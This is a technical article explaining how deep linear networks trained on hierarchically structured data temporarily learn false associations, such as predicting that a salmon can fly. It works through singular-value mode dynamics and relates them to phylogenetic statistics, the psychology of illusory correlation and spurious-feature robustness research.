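# Spurious feature correlations learned by neural networks from hierarchically structured data

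## Features that go together only because of a shared category

A neural network that learns facts about living things can temporarily predict that salmon fly, even though the correct answer for "can fly" is no in every training example about salmon. The prediction rises well above zero, then falls back, and the network reaches the correct answer if it trains for long enough. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) plotted this rise and fall for a small network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They called it an illusory correlation and compared it to the false beliefs of children who say that worms have bones.

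The error comes from the hierarchical structure of the data. Living things fall into categories nested within broader categories, and those closer together in the hierarchy share more features. A network with several layers usually learns the broad categories first. Until it learns the finer ones, it assigns each item the average features of its broad category. Because some animals fly and the salmon is an animal, the network predicts to some degree that the salmon flies.

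### Four items and seven features

The salmon belongs to a data set small enough to check by hand. The data set has four items, which the network answers questions about, and seven features, which are the properties it has to predict. Each entry is 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it does not.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
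| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli mention five properties in the paper's main text, but they make clear in the *Supplementary Information* that the simulation used all seven rows of the table. They also multiply the whole table by a constant, which changes the scale and pace of learning but not the pattern.

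The row for flying shows how a network can temporarily raise its prediction that the salmon flies. If the network treats all four items alike, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the row's average, 1/4. If it can tell animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon, its best predictions are 1/2 for both animals and 0 for both plants. Once it can tell all four items apart, it can predict 1 for the canary and 0 for the others. The salmon's value therefore goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 0. At the middle step, the salmon's squared error rises from 1/16 to 1/4, but the total for the row falls from 3/4 to 1/2 because the combined error for the canary, the oak and the rose falls by more.

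### How training produces the error

The network multiplies its input by two tables of adjustable numbers, called weights, one after the other. The input identifies the item with four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The first table turns this input into the activities of a middle or "hidden" layer, which had 16 units in the simulation. The second turns those activities into seven predictions, one for each feature. In symbols, ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight tables and ŷ is the list of predictions. This is a deep linear network because it uses only multiplication and addition.

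The weights start out small and random. The training procedure gives the network an item, compares its seven predictions with the correct column of the table, and adds up the squared differences. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this error fastest, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. This method is called gradient descent. One pass through all the items is called an epoch.

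The false prediction comes from weights that the two animals share. Training on the canary strengthens the links between its active hidden units and the output "can fly". The salmon activates much the same hidden units, because both animals move and lack roots, and training on those features has made their hidden activity similar. The salmon's prediction for flying therefore rises too, and training on the salmon lowers it again. While the two animals remain nearly identical in the hidden layer, their predictions for flying settle near one half, the average for the animals. The network learns the split between animals and plants first because that distinction accounts for more of the table, as measured by the table's singular values.

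A shallow network, with a single table of weights directly from items to features, does not have this problem. With inputs coded as above, it has a separate weight for each pairing of an item with a feature, and only the salmon's own examples change the weight from "salmon" to "can fly". Saxe and colleagues prove that its predictions move steadily towards their final values. A deep network's prediction can temporarily get worse under gradient descent, which keeps the total error over all items and features from rising but does not guarantee this for any single pairing.

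### Covariance within categories and between them

The salmon's error concerns one item and one property. Behind it lies a fact about pairs of features, and a standard identity from probability theory makes the fact exact. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means; dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If every item belongs to a category C, the law of total covariance splits the covariance of features X and Y into two parts:

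Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | C)] + Cov(E[X | C], E[Y | C])

The covariance of two features across a whole collection is their average covariance within categories plus the covariance between their category means. In a shared-category correlation, the within-category term is zero and the between-category term is not. The features are correlated across the collection but uncorrelated within each category.

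Suppose two features are each present with probability 0.8 in one category of 50 items and 0.2 in another category of 50. The features are independent within each category, so the within-category part of their covariance is 0. Both have an overall mean of 0.5, and their category means lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below it, so the between-category part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each feature has a variance of 0.25, so their correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

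On average, 34 of the 100 items would have both features, 34 would have neither, and 32 would have exactly one. The second feature is present in 68 percent of items with the first feature and 32 percent of items without it. The first feature therefore helps predict the second when the category is unknown, but it adds nothing once the category is known. In the first category, for example, the second feature is present 80 percent of the time whether or not the first is present. The correlation across the whole dataset is real, but it is a mistake to assume that it also holds within a category.

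*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that most sciences call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, and gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not directly change the brightness, because the phase of the moon accounts for the correlation. Similarly, when features go together only because they share a category, the category accounts for their correlation.

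In the four-item table, the within-category and between-category parts of the covariance between flying and swimming have opposite signs. One animal flies and the other swims, so the covariance among the animals is −1/4. Among the plants it is 0, which makes the average within-category covariance −1/8. The between-category part is +1/16, because animals average 1/2 on both features and plants average 0 on both. The full covariance is the sum of the two parts, −1/16. A network that has learned only the difference between animals and plants captures only the positive part. It predicts 1/2 for both flying and swimming for each animal, even though each animal does only one of them.

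### A tree as a source of data

Four hand-picked items cannot show whether such correlations are common, so Saxe and colleagues generate features with a random process that imitates evolution. The items are the leaves of a tree. For each feature, the process picks +1 or −1 with equal probability at the root and passes the value down every branch, changing its sign on each branch with a small probability ε. The value that reaches each leaf is that item's value for the feature. Each feature is generated independently of the others.

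The more ancestors two items share, the more similar they are. If their last common ancestor is d levels above them, the average product of their feature values is (1 − 2ε)^(2d). With ε = 0.1, this is 0.64 for siblings, 0.41 for items that share only a grandparent, and 0.26 one level further out. This pattern of similarity defines hierarchical data, and the tree produces it without linking any feature to any other.

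Yet many pairs of features end up correlated. In an eight-leaf tree that forks in two at each of three levels, again with ε = 0.1, a given feature takes opposite values on the two topmost branches with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Two independent features both do so about 3 percent of the time, which amounts to around 160 of the 4,950 pairs that 100 features form. For such a pair, each leaf still carries the value of its top branch with probability 0.82. This is very close to the worked example above, and the expected correlation has a magnitude of about 0.4. Half of these correlations are positive and half negative. Lower forks produce more of them within the narrower categories.

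Biologists met the same problem when they compared traits across species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that species belong to a family tree, so a statistical test that treats them as independent will find significant relationships too often. His "worst case" has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, with two traits that drift randomly and independently along the branches. An ordinary regression over the 40 points finds a significant slope (P < 0.05), although neither group shows one on its own. The slope arises because the ancestors of the two groups drifted apart in both traits, and a straight line always fits two group means. Felsenstein estimated that the 40 points amount to about 3 independent observations.

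A rank correlation, which does not assume that traits are normally distributed, is nearly as misleading (P < 0.065 on the same data). Random sampling does not help either. If two ancestral species each leave 100 almost identical descendants, a random sample of 50 of these descendants will still look like strong evidence for a relation between brain and body weight.

Felsenstein's remedy was to compare differences between neighbours on the tree, which he called contrasts. Subtracting one sister species from the other cancels whatever both inherited from their common ancestor. Eight species yield seven contrasts, which are independent of each other if one works down the tree in the right order. In the four-item table, canary minus salmon gives 0 for moving, +1 for flying and −1 for swimming, so the spurious association between flying and swimming disappears. However, the method requires the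 tree in advance, and a network doesn't have one at the start of training.

A single tree is also a simplification. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe's *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy* examines people's ratings of how well 85 properties apply to 50 mammals. A clustering program grouped the weasel with the raccoon and the squirrel, which it resembled, but the weasel was almost as similar to the fox and other predators. No single tree can put it in both places. Being a predator cuts across the taxonomy, as size does, and in one of the paper's small example tables one bird and one mammal share a predator feature. The ratings record what people know about mammals, which may differ from the facts of zoology, but a network could well encounter the same structure in human text. For such data, how much of a correlation lies within categories and how much between them depends on the grouping chosen. For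 example, claws and meat-eating may be correlated among mammals but not among predators.

### Four meanings that are easy to confuse

Saxe and colleagues use "illusory correlation" for a false belief about an item and a property, such as that salmon can fly. The term extends naturally to a false coupling of two properties, such as a prediction that whatever flies also swims. Both errors can come from the same incomplete learning, but they require different tests. Checking the table cell by cell is enough to find the first kind. Finding the second requires comparing two columns of predictions over many items, and this error can persist even when the network's average prediction for each property is correct.

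Psychologists had long used the term "illusory correlation" about people. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) quotes Chapman's 1967 definition, which covers reports of a correlation between two classes of events that are in fact uncorrelated, less correlated than reported, or correlated in the opposite direction. In the study that made the idea known, Chapman and Chapman asked clinicians which signs in a patient's drawing of a person went with which traits, and 91 percent linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness. The researchers then showed students drawings with symptom statements attached at random. The students reported the same links as the clinicians, although the material did not contain them. These associations come from what the observer already expects, whereas the network with the salmon starts with no expectations.

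In 1976, Hamilton and Gifford ran an experiment in which participants had no prior expectations about the groups they judged. According to *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*, by Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, participants read about 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of a larger group A, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of a smaller group B. The proportion of good acts was the same in both groups, but participants judged group B less favourably. Explanations include greater attention to rare acts by a rare group and poorer learning about the group with fewer examples. Sherman and colleagues propose another, in which people form an impression of the larger group first and then attend to whatever sets the smaller one apart, but they do not claim that any single account covers all the findings.

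Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, dispute that the judgement is an error. Someone who wants to estimate a rate in a whole population from a sample, with no other knowledge, should follow Laplace's rule of succession: add 1 to the number of cases and 2 to the sample size. For bad acts this gives 9/28, or 0.32, in group A and 5/15, or 0.33, in group B. The participants were therefore right to judge the rate higher in group B, but their choices put the two rates at 0.34 and 0.44, a gap about ten times as wide. Costello and Watts propose a model that adds noise in reasoning to the rule. The effect depends on one group being larger than the other, whereas the network makes its error about the salmon even though the canary and the salmon appear equally often in training.

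In research on robustness, which studies whether a trained network still works when conditions change, a spurious feature is part of the input. The standard example, also used in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), is a classifier trained to recognise waterbirds. Most waterbirds in its training photographs appear against water, so it comes to rely on the background and does worse on a waterbird photographed on land. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, from spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. Relying on spurious features is also called shortcut learning or Clever Hans, and both names appear in the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).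 Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the bearing of the people around him. A survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not predict it.

Water and waterbirds do go together in the waterbird classifier's training photographs, so longer training on the same photographs does not push the classifier to drop the connection. The prediction that a salmon can fly, by contrast, contradicts the training data from the first epoch, and the resulting error eventually removes it. The two literatures are closest on the subject of correlations between features. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Elastic Representation* that most work on robustness looks for features with a stable relation to the label and overlooks the harm that spurious correlations between features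 can do.

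## The exact theory of how a deep linear network gains and loses a false association

For deep linear networks, a short formula gives the network's prediction of whether a salmon can fly at every moment of training. Saxe and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2019. A deep linear network's two weight tables multiply out to a single table, so it can represent only what a shallow network can. Saxe (2019) points out in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* that any difference in how the two networks learn must therefore come from depth.

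### From single updates to average equations

After each item, gradient descent changes the two weight tables by

ΔW₁ = λW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ

Here λ is the learning rate, y is the correct list of features, and h = W₁x is the activity of the hidden layer. The superscript T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Both changes are proportional to the error y − ŷ. The change in W₁ also depends on W₂, and the change in W₂ also depends on W₁ through h.

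If λ is small, the weights hardly move during one epoch, and the sum of the changes over all P items depends only on averages over the data. Saxe and colleagues then treat time as continuous, which gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts epochs, and τ = 1/(Pλ) is the time constant of learning. The equations depend on the data only through two matrices. The input-output correlation matrix Σyx is the average of yxᵀ and measures how strongly each feature correlates with each input. Σx is the average of xxᵀ and measures how strongly the inputs correlate with one another. When each item has its own input unit, Σyx is the feature table and Σx is the identity matrix, both multiplied by 1/P. The calculations below omit this factor, which affects only the unit of time.

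### Splitting the table into modes

The two equations are hard to solve directly because every weight affects every other. The singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the difficulty. It writes the table as a sum of independent patterns, or modes:

Σyx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode has a vector v with one number per item, a vector u with one number per feature, and a strength s, its singular value. The v vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the u vectors.

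Counting shared features gives the singular values of the four-item table. Every item has three features. It shares two of them with its sibling (canary with salmon, oak with rose) and one with each item on the other side. Saxe and colleagues show that, in a regular hierarchy, the squared singular value for a category split is one member's total similarity to its own category, itself included, minus its total similarity to the sibling category. The canary's total similarity is 3 + 2 = 5 to the animals and 1 + 1 = 2 to the plants, so the split between animals and plants has singular value √(5 − 2) = √3. The split between canary and salmon has singular value √(3 − 2) = 1. The mode that weights all items equally has no sibling category to subtract, so its squared singular value is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

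| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value | Share of "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | +1/4 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | +1/4 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows what each mode adds to the salmon's entry for flying once the network has fully learned that mode. In general, this contribution is s times the feature's number in u times the item's number in v. Because only the canary flies, here it equals the canary's number in v times the salmon's. The four contributions add up to 0, the correct answer.

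### One equation for each mode

Saxe and colleagues rewrite both weight matrices in the coordinates defined by the modes. If the inputs are uncorrelated, Σx drops out of the equations, leaving only the singular values. If the weights start with no coupling between modes, none appears during training, and each mode develops independently. Correlated inputs also allow this separation if their correlations line up with the modes, a condition that *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) restates.

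Small random weights contain some coupling between modes, but training removes it. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes a repulsive force between every pair of modes, which pushes them towards independence. The solution that treats modes separately is therefore an approximation for a network with a random start, but it appears to be a good one. In *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) simulated the averaged equations from ten random starts on tree-structured data with 10,000 features, and the curves lay close to the theory.

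Let p be the strength of a mode in W₁ and q its strength in W₂. The averaged equations become

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The strength with which the whole network expresses the mode is a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). The equations also keep p² − q² constant, so if both strengths start near zero they stay nearly equal, and p² + q² is close to 2a. This leaves one equation in one unknown:

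τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the part of the mode still missing. It slows learning near the end, as one would expect of any method that corrects errors. The factor a comes from depth. Each layer learns in proportion to the strength of the other, so a mode that is weak in both layers grows slowly however large its error. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value a₀ and levels off at s:

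a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1) and comes within a₀ of its final strength after about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀). Apart from the logarithm, a mode with half the singular value takes twice as long. By the linear approximation in the 2013 paper, the steep part of the curve lasts roughly 2τ/s, regardless of a₀. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the flat stretch before a mode appears but don't slow its rise. This produces plateaus in training, where the error hardly falls, with sudden drops between them.

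### The salmon's prediction, worked through

A prediction is the sum of the shares that the modes contribute, each multiplied by the fraction of its mode learned so far. Writing g = a/s for that fraction, the salmon's prediction for flying is

¼ g(all items) + ¼ g(animals–plants) − ½ g(canary–salmon)

The numbers below are calculated for the unscaled table, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.0001 for every mode. The all-items mode is half learned at time 1.9, the animal–plant mode at 2.8, and the two modes with singular value 1 at 4.6. The total squared error is summed over all 28 entries.

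| Time | g, all items | g, animals–plants | g, canary–salmon | "Salmon can fly" | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 5.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 2.21 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
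| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The prediction moves toward the category averages of 1/4, 1/2 and 0 in turn. It peaks near 0.43 rather than 1/2 because the stages overlap, with the canary–salmon mode starting to grow before the animal–plant mode is complete. With a₀ = 0.00000001, the stages overlap less, so the prediction slows visibly near 1/4 and peaks at 0.49.

The first stage, the approach to the overall average, can differ in linear networks with bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to a layer's output. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) analyses such networks on a similar hierarchical task and finds that the bias terms change the early dynamics substantially.

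The hidden layer goes through the same stages. Saxe and colleagues prove that, apart from an arbitrary rotation, item i has hidden activity √a·vᵢ along each mode. The canary and the salmon differ only along the canary–salmon mode. In the worked example, the cosine similarity of their hidden activities (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions) falls from 0.92 when the false prediction peaks to 0.37 at the end of training.

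### Which entries go wrong

Saxe and colleagues give a rule for finding such errors: an entry's learning curve will change direction if the modes contribute to it with different signs. They conclude that such curves should be common even in an unchanging environment. This happens in the four-item table, where all 16 entries that should be 0 rise before falling back. The four entries that give an item its sibling's special feature, such as "salmon can fly" and "rose has bark", peak at 0.43. "Oak can move" and the three other entries that give an item the general feature of the wrong side of the hierarchy peak at 0.37, around time 2.3. The remaining eight, such as "oak can fly", reach only 0.18. The 12 entries that should be 1 climb steadily because no mode contributes to them negatively.

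In this rule, the signs matter only when the modes rise at different times. Modes with equal singular values rise together, so opposite contributions from two such modes cancel in the same proportion throughout training.

The modes depend on the whole table, so a fact about other items can change how the salmon's error develops. In the *Supplementary Information*, Saxe and colleagues add one feature that only the canary and the rose have, such as bright colour. The salmon's features stay the same, but the two weakest modes change. One now contrasts the bright items with the dull ones, and the other contrasts the canary and the oak with the salmon and the rose. A worked calculation gives singular values of about 2.86, 1.73, 1.36 and 1, and the contributions to "salmon can fly" become +0.24, +0.25, −0.24 and −0.25. The prediction still rises toward about one half, but it then falls in two steps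 instead of one, pausing near 1/4.

### A false link between flying and swimming

The same two modes that make the network associate the salmon with flying also make it associate flying with swimming. No item in the data does both, and the correlation between the two features over the four items is −1/3. When the network has learned only the all-items and animal–plant modes, its predictions for the two features are identical on every item, so their correlation is +1.

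The fractions g give the covariance of the two predictions at any time:

g(animals–plants)²/16 − g(canary–salmon)²/8

When both fractions are 1, the two terms are the between-category and within-category parts of the covariance in the data. The deep network learns them one after the other.

In the worked example, the correlation between the predictions for the two features is still 0.96 when the salmon's prediction for flying peaks. It stays positive until about time 5.05, when that prediction has already fallen to 0.15. At that point the individual entries look nearly correct, but the correlation has only just reached zero and still has to fall to −1/3.

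### Why the total error falls while one error grows

Between times 2 and 3 the salmon's prediction for flying goes from 0.16 to 0.39, away from the correct answer, and the total squared error more than halves. The averaged equations show where the push comes from. With uncorrelated inputs, the table of predictions Ŷ changes according to

τ dŶ/dt = E·W₁ᵀW₁ + W₂W₂ᵀ·E

where E is the table of errors, correct values minus predictions. W₁ᵀW₁ holds the similarities between the items' hidden activities. The first term therefore changes the salmon's entry for flying by a weighted sum of the flying errors of all four items, with more weight on items that resemble the salmon.

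When the all-items mode is complete and the animal–plant mode has a small strength a, the network predicts about 1/4 for flying for every item. This leaves an error of +3/4 for the canary and −1/4 for each of the others. The weights are (√7 + a)/4 for the canary and the salmon and (√7 − a)/4 for the plants, so the weighted sum of the errors is a/4, which is positive. The salmon's own error lowers its prediction, but the canary's error is three times as large and has the same weight. The second term, which works through similarities between features, adds another a/4.

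Gradient descent can increase the error on a single entry because it reduces the total error. Since the modes are at right angles to each other, the squared error summed over all entries is the sum of (s − a)² over the modes. Every term shrinks as its mode grows from near zero to s, so the total can only fall. The squared error of a single entry can rise because it also contains products of different modes' shortfalls, s − a. Some of these products are positive and some are negative, and they cancel only in the sum over the whole table.

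Learning the animal–plant mode, for instance, lowers the total error by 3. The rows for moving and roots account for 2 of this, as both become exactly right. The rows for flying, swimming, bark and petals account for 1/4 each. In each of these four rows, the entry for the sibling of the item that has the feature gets worse. The error on these four entries rises by 3/4 in total, while the error on all other entries falls by five times as much.

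Saxe and colleagues include a proof of the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which says that the k strongest modes give the smallest total squared error that any linear predictor built from k patterns can achieve. With two patterns, the best predictions for the four-item table include a value of 0.5 for the salmon flying. A different pair of patterns could set that entry to 0, but the total squared error would then exceed the minimum of 2. The false association results from using so few patterns, and it lasts until the network learns the next mode, or permanently if the hidden layer is too narrow to hold that mode.

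### How long the illusion lasts

An illusory correlation lasts roughly from the learning of the mode that creates it to the learning of the mode that cancels it. If the first has singular value s and the second s − Δ, Saxe and colleagues subtract the two learning times and obtain, for a gap Δ much smaller than s,

duration ≈ τΔ ln(s/a₀) / s²

The duration is proportional to the gap in strength between the two modes, so it is almost zero when they are nearly equal and long when a weak distinction lies below a strong one. The formula is only a rough guide for the salmon, where s = √3 and Δ = 0.73. It gives 2.4, while the exact difference between the two learning times is 3.6. Each learning time is measured until its mode is nearly complete. The prediction for the salmon stays above 1/4 from about time 2.3 to 4.6.

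Smaller initial weights prolong the false prediction, because its duration depends on the logarithm of a₀, but they prolong the rest of training too. In the example, the canary–salmon mode reaches its half-way point 1.8 units of time after the animal–plant mode does. This gap is 39 percent of the time the canary–salmon mode takes to get half way, and the share rises toward 1 − 1/√3, or 42 percent, as a₀ approaches zero. The false prediction therefore lasts throughout the plateau between the two transitions, and a network would keep it if training stopped there.

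### Singular values in a tree

The singular values of the tree model show whether the network always learns broad categories first. The square of the singular value is again the similarity within a category minus the similarity to its sibling, here multiplied by the number of features N. In the eight-leaf tree with ε = 0.1, siblings have a similarity of 0.64, so the squared singular value for the split between them is N(1 − 0.64) = 0.36N. Items in neighbouring pairs have a similarity of 0.41, so the squared singular value for the split between the pairs is N(1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.41) = 0.82N.

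| Distinction | Modes | Squared singular value, divided by N | Singular value for N = 100 | Relative learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all eight items) | 1 | 3.51 | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| The two main branches | 1 | 1.41 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| Pairs within a branch | 2 | 0.82 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Siblings within a pair | 4 | 0.36 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

The relative learning times ignore the logarithm. For a tree of any regular shape, with P leaves and M_k nodes at level k, the singular value at level l is

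s_l = √(NP × the sum of Δ_k/M_k from level l down to the leaves)

Here Δ_k is how much more similar two items are when their last common ancestor is at level k than when it is one level higher. At the root, which has no higher level, Δ_k is the similarity itself. Every term in the sum is positive and lower levels have fewer terms, so the singular values shrink from the root to the leaves. A deep linear network that starts from small weights therefore learns any such data from broad categories to narrow ones, a pattern known as progressive differentiation. If each node has many branches, the learning time grows roughly with the square root of the number of nodes at a level, and so exponentially with depth in the tree.

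The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many features. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues tested it on data with 200 features generated from a six-level tree, and the simulated singular values agreed with the predicted ones.

Suppose a feature has the value +1 on seven leaves and −1 on the eighth. Because the network learns the modes in this order, its prediction for the exceptional leaf first approaches the average over all eight leaves (0.75), then the averages over the groups of four (0.5) and two (0) that contain it, and finally its own value of −1. The prediction has the correct sign only once the network learns the weakest modes, which take about three times as long to learn as the strongest.

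Adding a level to the hand-made four-item table gives eight items, 15 features (one for each group and one for each item) and singular values of √15, √7, √3 and 1. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trains a network with 50 hidden units on a hierarchical data set of this size, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.001.

In some hierarchies, however, the network learns narrower distinctions before broader ones. If sibling categories have opposite features, their similarity is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the singular value of the split between them. The negative similarity also lowers the singular values of the broader categories that contain both. Saxe and colleagues construct hierarchies in which the network learns a middle or bottom level first for this reason. They connect the middle-level case with the psychological finding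 that people learn names like "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin". In such data, false predictions would come from the strongest distinctions, which may not be the broadest.

### Why a shallow network has no illusion

With a single weight table W and uncorrelated inputs, the averaged equation is τ dW/dt = Σyx − W. The strength b of each mode then obeys τ db/dt = s − b, without the extra factor that two layers produce, and its solution is

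b(t) = s(1 − exp(−t/τ)) + b₀·exp(−t/τ)

The two exponentials are the same for every mode. When Saxe and colleagues add up the contributions to a prediction, they can take these factors outside the sum, which leaves

ŷ(t) = y(1 − exp(−t/τ)) + ŷ(0)·exp(−t/τ)

Every prediction is a weighted average of its initial value and the correct answer. The weight shifts steadily from the first to the second, so the prediction cannot overshoot or turn back. The prediction for "salmon can fly" starts at 0 and stays there because the positive and negative contributions grow in proportion and cancel. At t = 0.69, all modes are half learned and the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/4 = 0.

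The supplement also covers longer chains. For L weight tables of equal initial strength, the equation for a mode is

τ da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)·(s − a)

Going from one weight table to two matters more than adding further layers. When L = 1, the exponent on a is zero and the equation reduces to the shallow one. When L = 2, it is the equation that produces the salmon's curve. Each further layer changes the exponent but keeps it above zero, and Saxe and colleagues report that extra depth alters the pace of learning while the S-shaped curves and the illusory correlations remain.

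The proof for the shallow network implies a more general condition that Saxe and colleagues do not state. No illusory correlation arises if, at every moment, all modes have completed the same fraction g(t) of the change from initial to final strength. Every prediction then equals ŷ(0) + g(t)(y − ŷ(0)), which moves directly to the correct answer y as long as g only increases. In the shallow network, g(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), which does not depend on the singular value s. In a deep linear network, g follows τ dg/dt = 2s·g(1 − g), so modes with different singular values progress at different rates from the beginning.

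The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If no two items share a feature, each mode concerns only one item, so no entry receives contributions of opposite sign and the modes can be learned in any order without creating a false association. The condition applies to any training method that keeps the predictions a sum of the data's modes, regardless of the number of layers or whether the method uses gradient descent. The fractions g measure how far such a method departs from the condition.

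## What the theory assumes, and when the false association stays

A shallow network, which has a single weight matrix, learns every mode at the same pace only if its inputs are uncorrelated. Saxe and colleagues conclude that shallow networks never produce illusory correlations, but their proof starts from an equation that no longer contains the input correlation matrix Σx. When inputs are correlated, Σx stays in the equation, and a shallow network can also predict that salmon fly.

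### Inputs that overlap

In the four-item example each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes the canary resemble the salmon. Pictures or descriptions of the two animals would overlap. Suppose that each item activates three of seven input units and shares two of them with its sibling and one with each item on the other side. The variances of the inputs along the four modes are then 7, 3, 1 and 1. For an input variance k, the shallow network's equation becomes τ db/dt = s − kb, so the pace of learning depends on k. With τ = 1, its prediction for "salmon can fly" is

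¼(1 − e^(−7t)) + ¼(1 − e^(−3t)) − ½(1 − e^(−t))

The calculated value rises from 0 to a peak of 0.24 at time 0.40, then falls back towards 0. Training on the canary strengthens the links from its three input units to "can fly", and the salmon activates two of those three. Here the inputs overlap from the start, whereas a deep network has to develop this overlap in its hidden layer.

The direction of the error depends on how the inputs overlap. If the inputs varied more along the fine distinctions than the broad ones, with variances of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the shallow network's prediction would first dip to −0.19.

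A deep network makes a larger and longer-lasting error with the first set of overlapping inputs. The equation for a mode is now τ da/dt = 2a(s − ka), and the singular values s of the input-output matrix are 7, 3, 1 and 1. Starting from a strength of 0.0001, the network has half learned the animal–plant mode by time 1.5 instead of 2.8, but it still takes until 4.6 to half learn the canary–salmon mode. The false prediction peaks at 0.49 instead of 0.43.

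Data generated from a tree should produce inputs of this kind. In *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026) use the leaves of a binary tree as inputs, where each child has a small probability of taking the opposite value to its parent. They derive the exact variance along every contrast between branches, given the value at the root. For three levels and a flip probability of 0.1, their formula gives a variance of 1.41 for the contrast between the two halves of the tree, 0.82 for neighbouring pairs and 0.36 for siblings. If the items' appearance follows the same tree as their other features, even a shallow network will learn the broad contrasts first.

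Saxe and colleagues justify the assumption of uncorrelated inputs by placing their network downstream of perception. They suggest that its input could come from an image-recognition network or from the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that researchers think makes similar patterns more distinct. They also show that correlated inputs can slow learning. When a deep linear network is trained to output how much wider than tall a rectangle is, its training time grows without limit as the correlation between width and height approaches 1. Learning to distinguish the salmon from the canary would also slow without limit as their inputs became more similar. If the inputs were identical, no network could distinguish the animals, and the prediction would stay at one half.

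### Step size and initial weights

The averaged equations hold when the learning rate λ is far below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value and P is the number of items. The illusion does not require such small steps. If the network updates its weights once per pass through all the items, a mode with singular value s grows by a factor of (1 + λPs)² at each update while it is still weak, so the network still learns modes with larger singular values first. Training stops converging only when the learning rate reaches about 1/(s₁P). Saxe and colleagues add that the network need not see all the features of an item at once, because random subsets give the same average update, apart from a scale factor.

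The initial weights matter more. The theory assumes that they are small and that both layers carry each mode about equally. Let c be the difference q² − p² between a mode's squared strengths in the second and first layers, which training keeps constant. The equation for the mode is then

τ da/dt = √(c² + 4a²)·(s − a)

With c = 0, this is the equation behind the salmon's curve. When c is very large, the square root is close to |c| for every mode, and depth no longer affects the order of learning. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, prove that the fraction learned approaches 1 − exp(−|c|t/τ) regardless of the singular value. All modes are then learned at the same rate, so no illusory correlation arises. For the four-item table, with modes that start at zero strength and line up with the data, the false prediction peaks at 0.21 when c = 0.2 and at 0.05 when c = 2.

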